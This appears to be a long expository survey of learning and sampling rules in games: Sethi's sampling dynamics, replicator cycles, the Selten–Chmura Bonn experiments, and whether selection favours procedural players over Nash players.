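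Another test would vary the feedback, because a payoff sampler needs only her own payoffs, while an action sampler or an impulse-balance player needs the payoff table and the opponents' choices. An experimenter could run game 1 once with full information and once showing players only their own payoff after each round. The second version would have to hide the table as well as the opponent's choice, because a player who has the table can work out the choice from her payoff. If she plays U and gets 0, for example, the opponent must have played R. If people played the same way in both versions, they probably weren't using the extra information. Payoff sampling with a fixed number of trials could not explain a difference between the versions.

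Researchers could also record what people look at by making players click to see past rounds, which they could sort by their own action or by the opponent's. A payoff sampler should compare her results from U with her results from D, and an action sampler should look up what opponents did. Someone driven by impulses should look mostly at the payoff she has just missed. The clicking may change how people choose, since they need to remember less and their attention can be observed, so choice frequencies should be checked against those from an ordinary session.

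Finally, the unused memory scores from Bonn could provide a test of action sampling, but the test needs care because larger samples do not always change behaviour. At the observed frequencies of game 1, player 1s would choose U 7.4% of the time with either seven or twelve observations, while player 2s would choose L 56% of the time with seven and 76% with twelve.

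## Where sampling leads a population over time

The procedural concepts give the frequencies at which play would stay, but not how players reach them. Evolutionary game theory offers an explanation that does not require anyone to calculate an equilibrium. Members of a large population occasionally sample, adopt whichever action did best, and so change the frequencies that later samplers face. A short proof shows that in completely mixed two-by-two games, this process always leads to the sampling equilibrium.

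### Sethi's equation of motion

Osborne and Rubinstein described their equilibrium informally as the steady state of a population with arrivals and departures. Sethi turned the description into an equation. Suppose that in a short time h a fraction h of the members leave, and that equally many newcomers arrive, try every action once and keep the best. The leavers remove h·α(a) users of action a. The newcomers add h·w(a, α), where w(a, α) is the probability that a wins the trials. The share of a therefore changes at the rate

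dα(a)/dt = w(a, α) − α(a).

One unit of time is the average time a member stays in the population. The same equation describes a fixed population in which each member revises their action once per unit of time on average. The shares stop changing exactly when w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a, so the rest points are the S(1) equilibria.

A population may never reach a particular rest point. A rest point is asymptotically stable if a population that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. Sethi used this test to choose between equilibria, and the equilibrium a game theorist would expect sometimes fails it.

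In the exchange of books, for example, "nobody gives" is an S(1) equilibrium. Suppose 2% of people start giving one book. When a newcomer tries keeping both books, she almost always meets someone who gives nothing, and gets 2. When she tries giving one book, she gets 4 if she meets a giver, and when she tries giving both, she gets 3 if she meets one. The chance of meeting a giver is 2% in each trial, so about 4% of newcomers decide to give. The share of givers grows, and in Sethi's simulation a population that began with 98% non-givers moved quickly to the equilibrium in which almost half the people give something.

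In the evolutionary models economists usually use, an action spreads when its average payoff is higher, so a population never settles where people use a dominated action. In Sethi's dynamics, an action spreads when its chance of winning the trials is greater than the share of people using it, and it can win by luck.

When players try each action once, a dominated action cannot survive in a two-player game with two actions. Sethi proves that one can survive when there are three or more players. In his example, three or more people decide how much to contribute to a common fund that returns β to everyone for each unit given. If β lies between one half and one, contributing nothing is each person's best action, but a population of samplers moves away from it. People do contribute in such experiments, although Sethi notes that altruism would also explain this.

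### Why play settles in completely mixed games

In a two-by-two game with separate populations of player 1s and player 2s, let w₁(q) be the probability that a sampling player 1 chooses U, and w₂(p) the probability that a sampling player 2 chooses L. Then

dp/dt = w₁(q) − p and dq/dt = w₂(p) − q.

The equations have only one rest point, the sampling equilibrium that Selten and Chmura proved to be unique.

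Next, no path can form a closed loop. As the points in a small patch of the square of all pairs (p, q) move, the patch's area changes at a relative rate called the divergence, which is the derivative of dp/dt with respect to p plus the derivative of dq/dt with respect to q. Since w₁ does not depend on p and w₂ does not depend on q, the divergence is −1 − 1 = −2 everywhere, so after time t the area of any patch is multiplied by e⁻²ᵗ. The region inside a closed loop would instead keep its area, because no point could cross the loop, so such a loop cannot exist. This argument is known as Bendixson's criterion.

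Paths also cannot leave the square, because w₁ and w₂ always lie between 0 and 1. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path confined to a bounded part of the plane either approaches a closed loop or comes arbitrarily close to a rest point. This system has no closed loops, and its only rest point is the sampling equilibrium. Near that point, a small deviation rotates clockwise around it and shrinks by the factor e⁻ᵗ, so a path that comes close enough cannot escape. Every path therefore converges to the sampling equilibrium.

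The table follows game 1 under payoff sampling with six trials, starting from the Nash frequencies.

| Time (average revisions per member) | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Rest point | 0.071 | 0.643 |

At first, most player 1s who sample see U do well and choose it. Player 2s respond by choosing R, U starts to fail, and after about four revisions per member the shares choosing each action have almost stopped changing. A person who actually tries each action six times needs twelve rounds for one revision, so four revisions would take about fifty rounds, a quarter of a Bonn session.

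The proof that closed loops are impossible still holds under some changes to its assumptions. If the populations revise at different speeds r₁ and r₂, the divergence is −(r₁ + r₂), which is still negative. If samplers keep their current action after a tie, ties slow the shrinking but do not stop it.

For the same reason, convergence is poor evidence for payoff sampling in particular. The convergence argument assumes only that a revising player's choice depends on the other population's frequencies and that the two response curves slope in opposite directions. Both conditions also hold for action sampling and quantal response, so a population that follows either rule will converge just as reliably to that rule's own equilibrium.

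### Replicator dynamics circle the Nash point

Evolutionary theorists more often use the replicator dynamics, in which the share of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. They come from biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring, but they also describe imitation. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that people who compare payoffs with one another after single matches, and copy the more successful with a probability proportional to the difference, move as a population in this way. With two populations,

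dp/dt = p(1 − p)[q·cL − (1 − q)cR] and dq/dt = q(1 − q)[(1 − p)dD − p·dU].

Write (p\*, q\*) for the Nash frequencies. In each of the Bonn games, cL + cR = dU + dD = 11, so the brackets equal 11(q − q\*) and −11(p − p\*). Consider the quantity

V = p\*·ln p + (1 − p\*)ln(1 − p) + q\*·ln q + (1 − q\*)ln(1 − q).

The rate of change of V is −11(p − p\*)(q − q\*) + 11(q − q\*)(p − p\*), which is zero. V has a single peak, at the Nash point, so a path on which V stays constant must follow a closed curve around that point. The population stays on the curve where it started and circles forever. This is true of both the partner games and the constant-sum games, because the equations contain only payoff differences.

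One consequence is easy to test. The equation for p can be rewritten as

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 11(q − q\*).

After a full circle p is back where it began, so the right-hand side must average zero, which means that q averages q\* over the circle. By the same argument, p averages p\*. Replicator dynamics therefore predict Nash frequencies on average, even though the population never settles there. A population of such imitators would have fitted the twelve games as badly as Nash equilibrium did.

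### Cycles in the laboratory

Sampling dynamics predict that cycles die out, while replicator dynamics predict that they last. The cycles in the Bonn groups were about as large in the second hundred rounds as in the first, which Xu and colleagues count in favour of replicator dynamics.

In all twelve games the net movement was clockwise, as both kinds of dynamics predict. It was significant at the 5% level in every game except game 9.

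Sampling could still explain persistent cycles. The equations describe very large populations, but with only four players in each role, one player switching actions changes a frequency by 0.25. Chance would repeatedly move such a group away from the sampling equilibrium, and each time it would spiral back clockwise. This would produce irregular clockwise movement of roughly constant size throughout the experiment. Testing whether the cycles fade would require much larger groups.

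Xu and colleagues also compared the speed of the cycles across games. Standard replicator dynamics predict 0.145 cycles per unit of time in game 1 and 0.419 in game 6, almost three times as many. Groups completed an average of three cycles in game 1 and ten in game 6, which is a similar ratio, and predicted and observed speeds were strongly related over the twelve games. But the distance of the Nash point from an even split accounted for the observed speeds just as well, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

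Part of the difference between the games probably comes from counting turns around the Nash point. To circle the Nash point of game 1, a group has to pass through the region above and to the right of it, where all four player 2s choose L and at least one player 1 chooses U. If players chose independently at the observed frequencies, a group would be in that region in about 6% of rounds, compared with about 28% for the corresponding region in game 6. Groups would therefore circle the Nash point less often in lopsided games under almost any rule of behaviour. A better comparison would count turns around each theory's own rest point. Action samplers with twelve observations would circle their rest point at similar speeds in the two games, taking about 2.7 units of time per turn in game 1 and 2.2 in game 6. The original data would be enough for this comparison.

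Rock-paper-scissors is the other game in which experimenters have looked for cycles. Tim Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins found them in continuous play where subjects could see what the whole group was doing. Xu, Hai-Jun Zhou and Zhijian Wang found them with random matching and separate rounds, where each subject saw much less. In both experiments the cycles ran in the direction evolutionary models predict, as players moved towards whatever beat the currently popular action.

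Both kinds of dynamics again move in that direction. If each revising player observes one opponent and plays the action that beats what she saw, the share of each action changes at a rate equal to the share of the action it beats minus its own share. A population that starts with too much rock then has too much paper and later too much scissors, but each excess is smaller than the last, and the shares approach one third each. Deciding between the theories would require measuring whether cycles in large groups shrink.

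Some experimental results also conflict with any theory in which players always move to the action with the higher payoff. Daniel Stephenson showed subjects the exact payoff each action would earn at every moment of a game between attackers and defenders. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, report that 10% to 20% of Stephenson's subjects nevertheless switched from a better action to a worse one. Sampling error cannot explain these switches, because the subjects did not need to sample. Mistakes of the kind quantal response assumes are a more natural explanation.

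### What a second trial changes

In completely mixed games, the number of trials changes where the rest point is but never affects whether the population reaches it. In other games, it can determine what kind of outcome the population reaches.

Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, develop a general theory of sampling. A revising player chooses which actions to test, tests each a fixed number of times against new opponents, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff, breaking ties by some rule. In Sethi's model, a special case, she tests every action once and splits ties evenly. Sandholm and his coauthors prove that a strictly dominant action takes over the whole population if players test each action often enough. With few trials, an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same action can be unstable even if that action is strictly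 the best reply to itself. A few deviants may undermine it by raising the payoffs another action earns in its trials, or by lowering those of the equilibrium action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a second trial can matter a lot. Suppose 1% of a population cooperates. A newcomer who tries each action once prefers cooperation slightly less than 1% of the time, so cooperation slowly disappears.

When 1% of the population cooperates, a player who tries cooperation k times has about a k% chance of meeting a cooperator in one of those trials. If she does, her total from cooperation is 1 − (k − 1)l, where l is what a cooperator loses against a defector, while defection has paid nothing. She therefore cooperates if l is below 1/(k − 1), and the share of cooperators grows. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) prove in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that if the gain from defecting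 against a cooperator is also below 1/(k − 1), every population that starts with some cooperators and some defectors converges to the same mixture, with between 28% and 50% cooperating.

They compare this with a survey by Friederike Mengel of 29 laboratory sessions in which subjects played the prisoner's dilemma with strangers. On average, 37% of choices were cooperative. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on the gain from defecting, which resembles the condition for defection to be unstable. The match is weaker than it appears from the averages, because the median l in those sessions was one, and when l is above one, two trials of each action lead to no cooperation.

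Hawk–dove games model bargaining between, say, buyers and sellers of houses. In one of Sethi's examples, two doves get 2 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 3 while the dove gets 1, and two hawks get nothing. Under replicator dynamics, or any other dynamics in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common, almost every starting point leads to a convention in which one side always plays hawk and the other always plays dove.

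If each sampler tries both actions once, any pair of hawk shares that adds up to 100% is a rest point, and the starting point determines which one the populations reach. If each sampler tries both actions twice, the conventions are unstable. Suppose that 99% of buyers are hawks and 99% of sellers are doves. A new seller has about a 2% chance of meeting a dove in one of her two trials of hawk. If she does, hawk earns her 3 in total, against 2 from dove, so she becomes a hawk. A new buyer has about a 2% chance of meeting a hawk in one of his two trials of hawk. If he does, hawk earns him 3, against 4 from dove, so he becomes a dove. Both minorities grow until half of each side plays hawk and a quarter of all meetings end in conflict.

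Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber derive general conditions for such outcomes. Action samplers behave differently from payoff samplers. If they all observe the same number of opponents, and at least two, they reach one of the conventions from almost any start. Mixed behaviour can be stable among them only if some rely on small samples and others on larger ones, as families who have sold one house and professional house traders plausibly do. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023), the later version of the paper, extends this result to coordination games in general.

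In laboratory hawk–dove games, populations did move to one of the conventions, but the experimenters showed subjects the exact payoff of each action. Arigapudi and colleagues predict that conflict will persist in certain hawk–dove games if subjects see only what their own opponent did. The Bonn subjects had that kind of feedback, but their play cannot be used to test the prediction because a completely mixed game has no convention to reach.

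Osawa studies populations near a completely mixed equilibrium whose members sample opponents and also make logit mistakes. As samples grow and mistakes become rarer together, the rest point approaches the Nash frequencies, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves it. If an action has a Nash share of 1/11 (about 9%) and becomes less attractive as more people use it, a population whose members sample 100 opponents and make almost no mistakes would use it about 13% of the time.

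The population stays near this rest point if, whenever some members switch actions, the actions they join lose payoff relative to the ones they left. It moves away if the actions they join gain relative payoff. These results are for a single population that plays against itself, so they do not directly cover games between player 1s and player 2s. For those games, the divergence argument is enough, because a logit reply to a sample still depends only on the other population.

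### What the dynamics assume

The drift explains how a population of samplers reaches its equilibrium without anyone calculating it, but not why its members sample. The same equations lead logit players to quantal response equilibrium, so in completely mixed games the evolutionary argument supports each of these theories equally.

The number of trials is also an assumption, and the prisoner's dilemma and hawk–dove games show how much the outcome depends on it. Sethi's equation has no mechanism that moves a population from one sample size to another. That would require players with different sample sizes, or different rules, to compete.

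In the equations, newcomers sample once and then keep their action. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Bonn subjects, who changed action in about 26% of rounds. They may have been revising nearly all the time, perhaps based on a few rounds they remembered.

Lyu, Li and Xu (2022) avoided part of this problem by supplying the sample themselves. Their subjects played coordination games, starting from an action assigned by the experimenters, and after each round saw the two or seven most recent choices of players in their group. According to Arigapudi and colleagues, best replies to those samples accounted for about 80% of behaviour. Many of the exceptions came from subjects who kept choosing the action that would be better for everyone to teach the others to follow, often successfully. The result supports the assumption that people reply to a sample when they are shown one, but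 it provides much less evidence about how many past rounds they would consult from memory.

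## Whether selection favours procedural players over Nash players

The sampling dynamics assume that people sample. Another kind of evolutionary explanation is meant to show why they do. In this explanation, people use different decision rules, the rules that earn more become more common, and limited rationality survives because it earns more than full rationality. Bairagya and Chakraborty make this argument for the payoff sampler who tries each action once.

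### Samplers and maximisers in a modified stag hunt

Their game starts from the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for less alone. A player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | S |
| **Defect** | T | 0 |

In the usual stag hunt, the payoffs are ordered 1 > T ≥ 0 > S. Bairagya and Chakraborty change the order to 1 > 0 > S > T, which makes defecting against a cooperator the worst outcome for the defector. They argue that humans care about their reputation and would rather be cheated than cheat. In both versions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are Nash equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

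With S = −1 and T = −1.5, an expected-utility maximiser cooperates if she thinks her partner will do so with probability above 2/7, or about 29%. A sampler imagines one trial of each action, drawing her partner's choice each time from her belief, and picks the action that does better. Suppose she believes that her partner cooperates with probability x. She then cooperates if her partner cooperates in the trial of cooperation, or if he defects in that trial but cooperates in the trial of defection, since S is better than T. Her probability of cooperating is therefore x + (1 − x)x = x(2 − x), which is larger than x unless x is 0 or 1.

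When two players meet, each starts with some belief about the other. Each works out how the other would reply, counts that reply as one more observation and adjusts her belief. They repeat this until their beliefs settle, and those beliefs determine what they play. Bairagya and Chakraborty average the resulting payoffs over all possible starting beliefs and treat the average as the rule's reproductive success.

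Two samplers end up cooperating from every start except the one in which both are certain that the other will defect. Two maximisers end up defecting if both start below the threshold, and sometimes if only one does. Solving the belief equations for S = −1 and T = −1.5 gives these average payoffs:

| Payoff to | Against a sampler | Against a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Maximiser | 0.90 | 0.89 |

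A rule is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers using another rule earn less against the established population than the residents do, or earn the same but do worse than the residents against newcomers. Samplers pass this test because they earn 1 while a maximiser among them earns 0.90. Maximisers fail it here because a sampler among them earns slightly more than they do. Bairagya and Chakraborty find that samplers are stable for every S and T in the modified game, while maximisers are stable only for a small range of payoffs.

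The result also holds in finite populations, where a rule can take over by luck. At any population size, a single maximiser's descendants are less likely to take over than if the rules made no difference to payoffs. If mutations keep arriving and random shocks constantly disturb selection, the population spends almost all its time near the all-sampler state as the shocks become small. Maximisers who form their beliefs at random do no better.

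Samplers who try each action twice fall between one-trial samplers and maximisers. A population of them can get stuck in mutual defection for some payoffs. One-trial samplers always resist invasion by two-trial samplers, but two-trial samplers can resist invasion by one-trial samplers over a wider range of payoffs than maximisers can.

### What the advantage depends on

Samplers in this model earn more because the game has a good and a bad equilibrium and their errors push them out of the bad one, not because they ever outwit a maximiser.

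Whether selection favours samplers depends on the modified payoffs. In the ordinary stag hunt, a trial of cooperation wins exactly when it meets a cooperator, so a sampler cooperates with probability x and her errors don't favour either action. The beliefs of two samplers then settle halfway between their starting points. With S = −0.5 and T = 0.25, two samplers would earn 0.24 on average and two maximisers 0.73. The case for samplers is therefore no stronger than the claim that early humans felt worse about cheating a willing partner than about being cheated.

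Whether mutual defection is stable among samplers also depends on the number of trials. Suppose almost everyone defects and a player tries each action k times. At most one of her trials is likely to meet a cooperator. If she cooperates in that trial, her total payoff is 1 + (k − 1)S from cooperation and 0 from defection. If she defects in it, her total payoff is kS from cooperation and T from defection. Mutual defection is stable if neither case favours cooperation. With six trials of each action, this happens when S is below −1/5 and T is above 6S, as with S = −1 and T = −1.5. Six trials fit the Bonn data best, and samplers with that many trials can get stuck in mutual defection much as maximisers do.

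Bairagya and Chakraborty also assume that both players know the payoff table and each other's rule, since each has to predict how the other would reply. The literal payoff sampler of Osborne and Rubinstein needs to know neither. Bairagya and Chakraborty suggest, more plausibly, that members of a hunter-gatherer band of a few dozen people could have learned the same beliefs by watching one another. Even then, a maximiser's advantage or disadvantage depends on others recognising and adjusting to her. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 how much such recognition matters for the related question of which preferences evolve. Preferences that differ from a player's true payoffs can survive and change the outcome if opponents can see them. Otherwise, stable play has to be a Nash equilibrium.

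### From coordination to completely mixed games

Bairagya and Chakraborty cite Selten and Chmura's 2008 article as evidence that people are procedurally rational. They write that the equilibria of procedurally rational players come closest to what experimenters observe in two-by-two games. The article supports their model less than it seems to, because its twelve games have no good and bad equilibrium to choose between. Also, since the 2011 correction, payoff sampling has fitted those games only about as well as three other concepts.

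Follow-up work has not shown whether selection favours procedural players in completely mixed games. Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *A game played by tandem-running ants*, suggest that the stag-hunt result may also explain why people in these games play more like procedural players, but their own evidence is from another coordination game. In the species they study, an ant that knows the way to a new nest leads one nestmate there at a time, then returns for the next. The experimenters narrowed part of the path so that a returning leader would run into a pair coming the other way. When the ants couldn't squeeze past each other, the returning leader always turned round, as the stable sampling equilibrium predicts. But the prediction depends on two unknown parameters, and the researchers searched for values that fit the data. A later paper by Bairagya, Jonathan Newton and Chakraborty,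 which Baker (2026) lists in *Report NEP-EVO-2026-02-16*, is about the prisoner's dilemma.

#### A Nash player among procedural players

The calculation below, which is not from a published paper, uses only the payoff differences to show how a Nash player would do in a completely mixed game. Suppose that points measure reproductive success, everyone plays both roles equally often, and the residents play (p, q). A mutant plays the Nash frequencies (pN, qN).

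When the mutant is player 1, U earns her q·cL − (1 − q)cR more than D. Since qN = cR/(cL + cR), this equals (q − qN)(cL + cR). She plays U more often than the residents by pN − p, so she gains

(pN − p)(q − qN)(cL + cR).

When she is player 2, L earns her (pN − p)(dU + dD) more than R, and she plays L more often than the residents by qN − q. Adding the gains from both roles gives

(pN − p)(q − qN)[(cL + cR) − (dU + dD)].

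In all twelve Bonn games, each player's payoff differences add up to 11, so the bracket is zero and the mutant earns the same as the residents, whatever p and q are.

In game 1, a Nash mutant earns as much as a resident when both play the two roles equally often. The Nash mixture earns 9.09 points as player 1 and 8.91 as player 2 against any opponent, a total of 18. Two residents who meet also share 18 points, so a resident's average payoffs in the two roles also add up to 18. At the observed frequencies, the mutant earns 0.03 points less than a resident as player 1 and 0.03 more as player 2. The partner games add points that depend only on the opponent's choice, so mutants and residents gain equally from them.

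Nash players don't gain from becoming common either, since every strategy earns the same against a Nash opponent. Selection is therefore neutral between Nash players and any others, whatever their shares of the population, so Nash players and samplers will not drive each other out. The stag-hunt result, in which one rule clearly beats the other, has no counterpart in these games.

The exact tie results from Selten and Chmura's choice of payoffs. Doubling player 1's payoffs in game 1 would not change the play that the sampling concepts and impulse balance predict, but at the observed frequencies a Nash mutant would then earn 0.03 points less than the residents over the two roles. If player 2's payoffs were doubled instead, the mutant would earn 0.03 points more. In other completely mixed games, selection can therefore go either way, depending on which role has more at stake, and the differences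 may be very small.

Separate populations might also play the two roles, as predators and prey do. Nash players would then do well in one role and badly in the other. In game 1, payoff samplers who try each action six times settle at (0.071, 0.643). Nash players would earn about 0.06 points a round more than samplers as player 2s, so they would spread. As L became more common, player 1s would choose U more often, until they reached the Nash frequency of 1/11 and the advantage disappeared. By then about 31% of player 2s would be Nash players, and player 2s would still choose L only 67% of the time. Nash players would have no advantage as player 1s, because the samplers in that role would now choose U as often as they do.

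#### Players who track the actual frequencies

Neutrality applies only to a player who plays the Nash mixture regardless of what others do. A player who knows the actual frequencies and best-replies to them always earns at least as much as the residents. Based on the losses from not best-replying in the Bonn data, she would gain about 0.23 points over one round in each role in game 1 and about 0.85 in game 7.

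Selection therefore favours this kind of rationality, but it need not eliminate the samplers, because best repliers change the frequencies as they spread. At the Nash frequencies of game 1, 56% of six-trial samplers choose U, compared with 1/11 of the population in equilibrium. If best repliers never chose U, the overall share would be 1/11 when samplers made up 16% of the population. With that many samplers or fewer, the population can stay at the Nash frequencies, where every action earns the same and selection stops. A minority of samplers would therefore survive among perfectly informed opponents even if being informed did not reduce payoffs. But the population as a whole would then play the Nash frequencies, which the Bonn subjects did not.

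### What the group earns

Procedural play can be better for a group even when it gives no individual an advantage. In game 7, the two players' payoffs add to 18 at DL, and U and R each add 4 points to the total. The average total is therefore 18 + 4p + 4(1 − q). The Nash frequencies give 18.7 points a round, while the frequencies that people actually played give 20.3. Both roles gain, with player 1s averaging 10.6 points instead of 9.5 and player 2s 9.7 instead of 9.3.

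The same comparison for all six partner games, also an original calculation from the published frequencies, gives:

| Game | Total at Nash equilibrium | Total at observed play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.73 | 20.31 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 14.36 | 14.99 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 15.09 | 15.28 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 12.09 | 12.33 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 10.27 | 10.36 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 9.64 | 9.67 | 0.03 |

In the constant-sum games the total is fixed, so there is nothing for the group to gain.

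If separate groups competed and richer groups grew faster, groups of procedural players would do better than groups of Nash players in the partner games. Nash players inside a procedural group would not undermine this advantage, since they earn the same as their neighbours, but best repliers would, because they earn more while reducing the group's total. In game 7, for example, a best-replying player 1 never plays U, although U adds 4 points to the total whatever player 2 does.

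The group advantage deserves little weight, because it depends on how the games were designed. If Selten and Chmura had subtracted 4 points from a player's payoff when the opponent plays U or R, instead of adding them, the two players' total payoff would be 18 − 4p − 4(1 − q). Action samplers with 12 observations would then earn 16.5 points together, compared with 17.3 at the Nash frequencies. A general theory of why procedural rationality evolved cannot depend on games in which a player's mistakes happen to help the opponent.

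### Rules that compete across many games

People play many different games, and selection presumably acts on a rule's overall performance across them. Only about one in eight two-by-two games with payoffs drawn at random is completely mixed. Selection would then depend mostly on how well rules do in other games.

In *Cold play*, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2021) simulated this kind of evolution with 2,000 artificial agents, each using a small computer program to choose an action in any two-player game. The agents played games they had never seen, and the simulation replaced weak programs with copies of successful ones, some altered or recombined. They repeated the simulation 100 times. After 100,000 rounds, nearly all the programs within a run chose the same action in almost every game.

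The evolved programs played a pure Nash equilibrium in 86% of the games that had one. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé then compared them with Nash players in games with exactly one pure equilibrium:

| Average payoff to | Against evolved programs | Against Nash players |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved programs | 9.09 | 7.51 |
| Nash players | 7.76 | 8.69 |

A Nash player in the evolved population would lose 1.33 points. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé rightly conclude that the evolved programs are well protected against Nash players, but the table also shows that an evolved program among Nash players would lose 1.18. Each rule does better than the other in a population of its own kind, so whichever is established first would probably persist. A player who could always best-reply to the evolved population would earn 8% more than its members. But in games with one pure equilibrium, that player would lose 7.8%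 by deviating if the opponent best-replied in turn.

These comparisons leave out completely mixed games, which have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the evolved population chose each action a third of the time, as Nash equilibrium predicts. The program that Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé print as typical guesses that the opponent will make the mistake that loses them the least payoff, and plays a best reply to that guess. In game 1, it always plays D as player 1 and L as player 2. DL is also the most common outcome in Nash equilibrium, but the program plays L far more often than subjects did in the Bonn data. The programs play a game once, without feedback, so they have no frequencies to learn from.

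Germano's *Stochastic Evolution of Rules for Playing Normal Form Games* treats the same problem mathematically. In each period a game is drawn at random from a fixed class, and each rule's share grows with its payoff in that game. Averaging the payoffs over the class gives an "average game" in which the strategies are the rules. Germano proves that a rule that does strictly worse than another in the average game almost surely disappears. If the shares converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium of the average game.

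A Nash equilibrium among rules does not require the rules to play Nash equilibrium in each game. Germano gives an example in which one player's rule always recommends an action that no Nash equilibrium uses, and no new rule could strictly dominate that rule. But when he lets seven or so simple rules compete in random two-by-two games, only the one that picks the risk-dominant Nash equilibrium (roughly, the safer one when players are unsure which equilibrium the others expect) survives the repeated removal of dominated rules. Non-Nash rules can therefore survive selection over varied games, but there is no general reason to expect them to.

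Impulse balance relies on regret, which has had some success in this kind of competition. Galeazzi and Franke's *Smart Representations* has players with different ways of evaluating payoffs compete in 100,000 random symmetric games. Among players who had no idea how likely the opponent's actions were, those who minimised their largest possible regret earned 6.66 on average in games with two actions, while those who maximised their worst possible payoff earned 6.48. With up to ten actions, though, regret minimisers did worse than players who assumed that every opposing action was equally likely and maximised their average payoff.

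Minimising the largest regret is quite different from balancing impulses. In game 1, a regret minimiser would always play D as player 1 and R as player 2. The two-action results also include no completely mixed game, because every symmetric game with two actions has a pure equilibrium.

How players compare rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) studies firms that choose how much to produce. Some imitate whichever firm made the highest profit, and others best-reply to what the rest produced last time. When both kinds are present in fixed numbers, imitators earn more, which led Burkhard Schipper to conjecture in 2009 that imitation would take over. But when everyone imitates, firms tend to produce so much that all of them earn less than if everyone best-replied. The paper lets firms switch to rules with the best average record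 and finds that either rule can take over in the long run. A single mistaken switch can move an industry of imitators to best replies, because the switching firm's profits can temporarily exceed the imitators' historical average.

### What simple rules save

The most common argument for simple rules is that they take little effort. Bairagya and Chakraborty leave the cost of sampling to later work. In the Bonn games, best-replying to the actual frequencies would earn the average subject only 0.2 cents more a round in game 1 and 0.7 cents more in game 7. If tracking opponents takes more effort than that gain is worth, a simpler rule does better.

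The argument favours some simple rules more than others. A player 1 in game 1 who samples U by playing it six times loses 2.4 points each time compared with D, or about 14 points. The average player 1 lost only 38 points by choosing U over the whole session, so sampling twice would lose her about three quarters of that before she made any mistaken choice. An action sampler avoids this loss because she can learn from what opponents do while she plays D, and impulse balance needs no trials of U either.

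Nash play takes little effort in these games, since anyone who sees the payoff table can find the frequencies with two divisions and use them for 200 rounds. A stronger argument for procedural play is that the Nash calculation requires the opponent's payoffs, which people outside a laboratory seldom know, and must be repeated for every new game. Payoff sampling works in any game without that information. Nash players have no advantage in games like the Bonn ones, so someone who had learned to sample elsewhere would lose nothing to them by continuing to do so.

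Extra reasoning can also be a disadvantage when it carries no direct penalty. In the simulations of *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), players who reason one step ahead take over the population because each additional step amplifies the noise in a player's thinking. Similarly, in *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), selection stops at a finite sensitivity to payoffs in many snowdrift games, which have the same structure as hawk–dove games. This is some support for the idea behind quantal response, that noisy choice can be an evolutionary outcome.

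Costs can also let different rules coexist. In 1980, John Conlisk analysed a population in which some people pay to adapt to current conditions and others follow an outdated convention for free. In a completely mixed game, best repliers who paid for information would spread only until their remaining advantage equalled what they paid, and play would stop short of the Nash frequencies by an amount that depends on the cost. Nobody has measured this cost for the Bonn games, but researchers could estimate it by selling subjects a running count of the opponents' choices and seeing how much they would pay.
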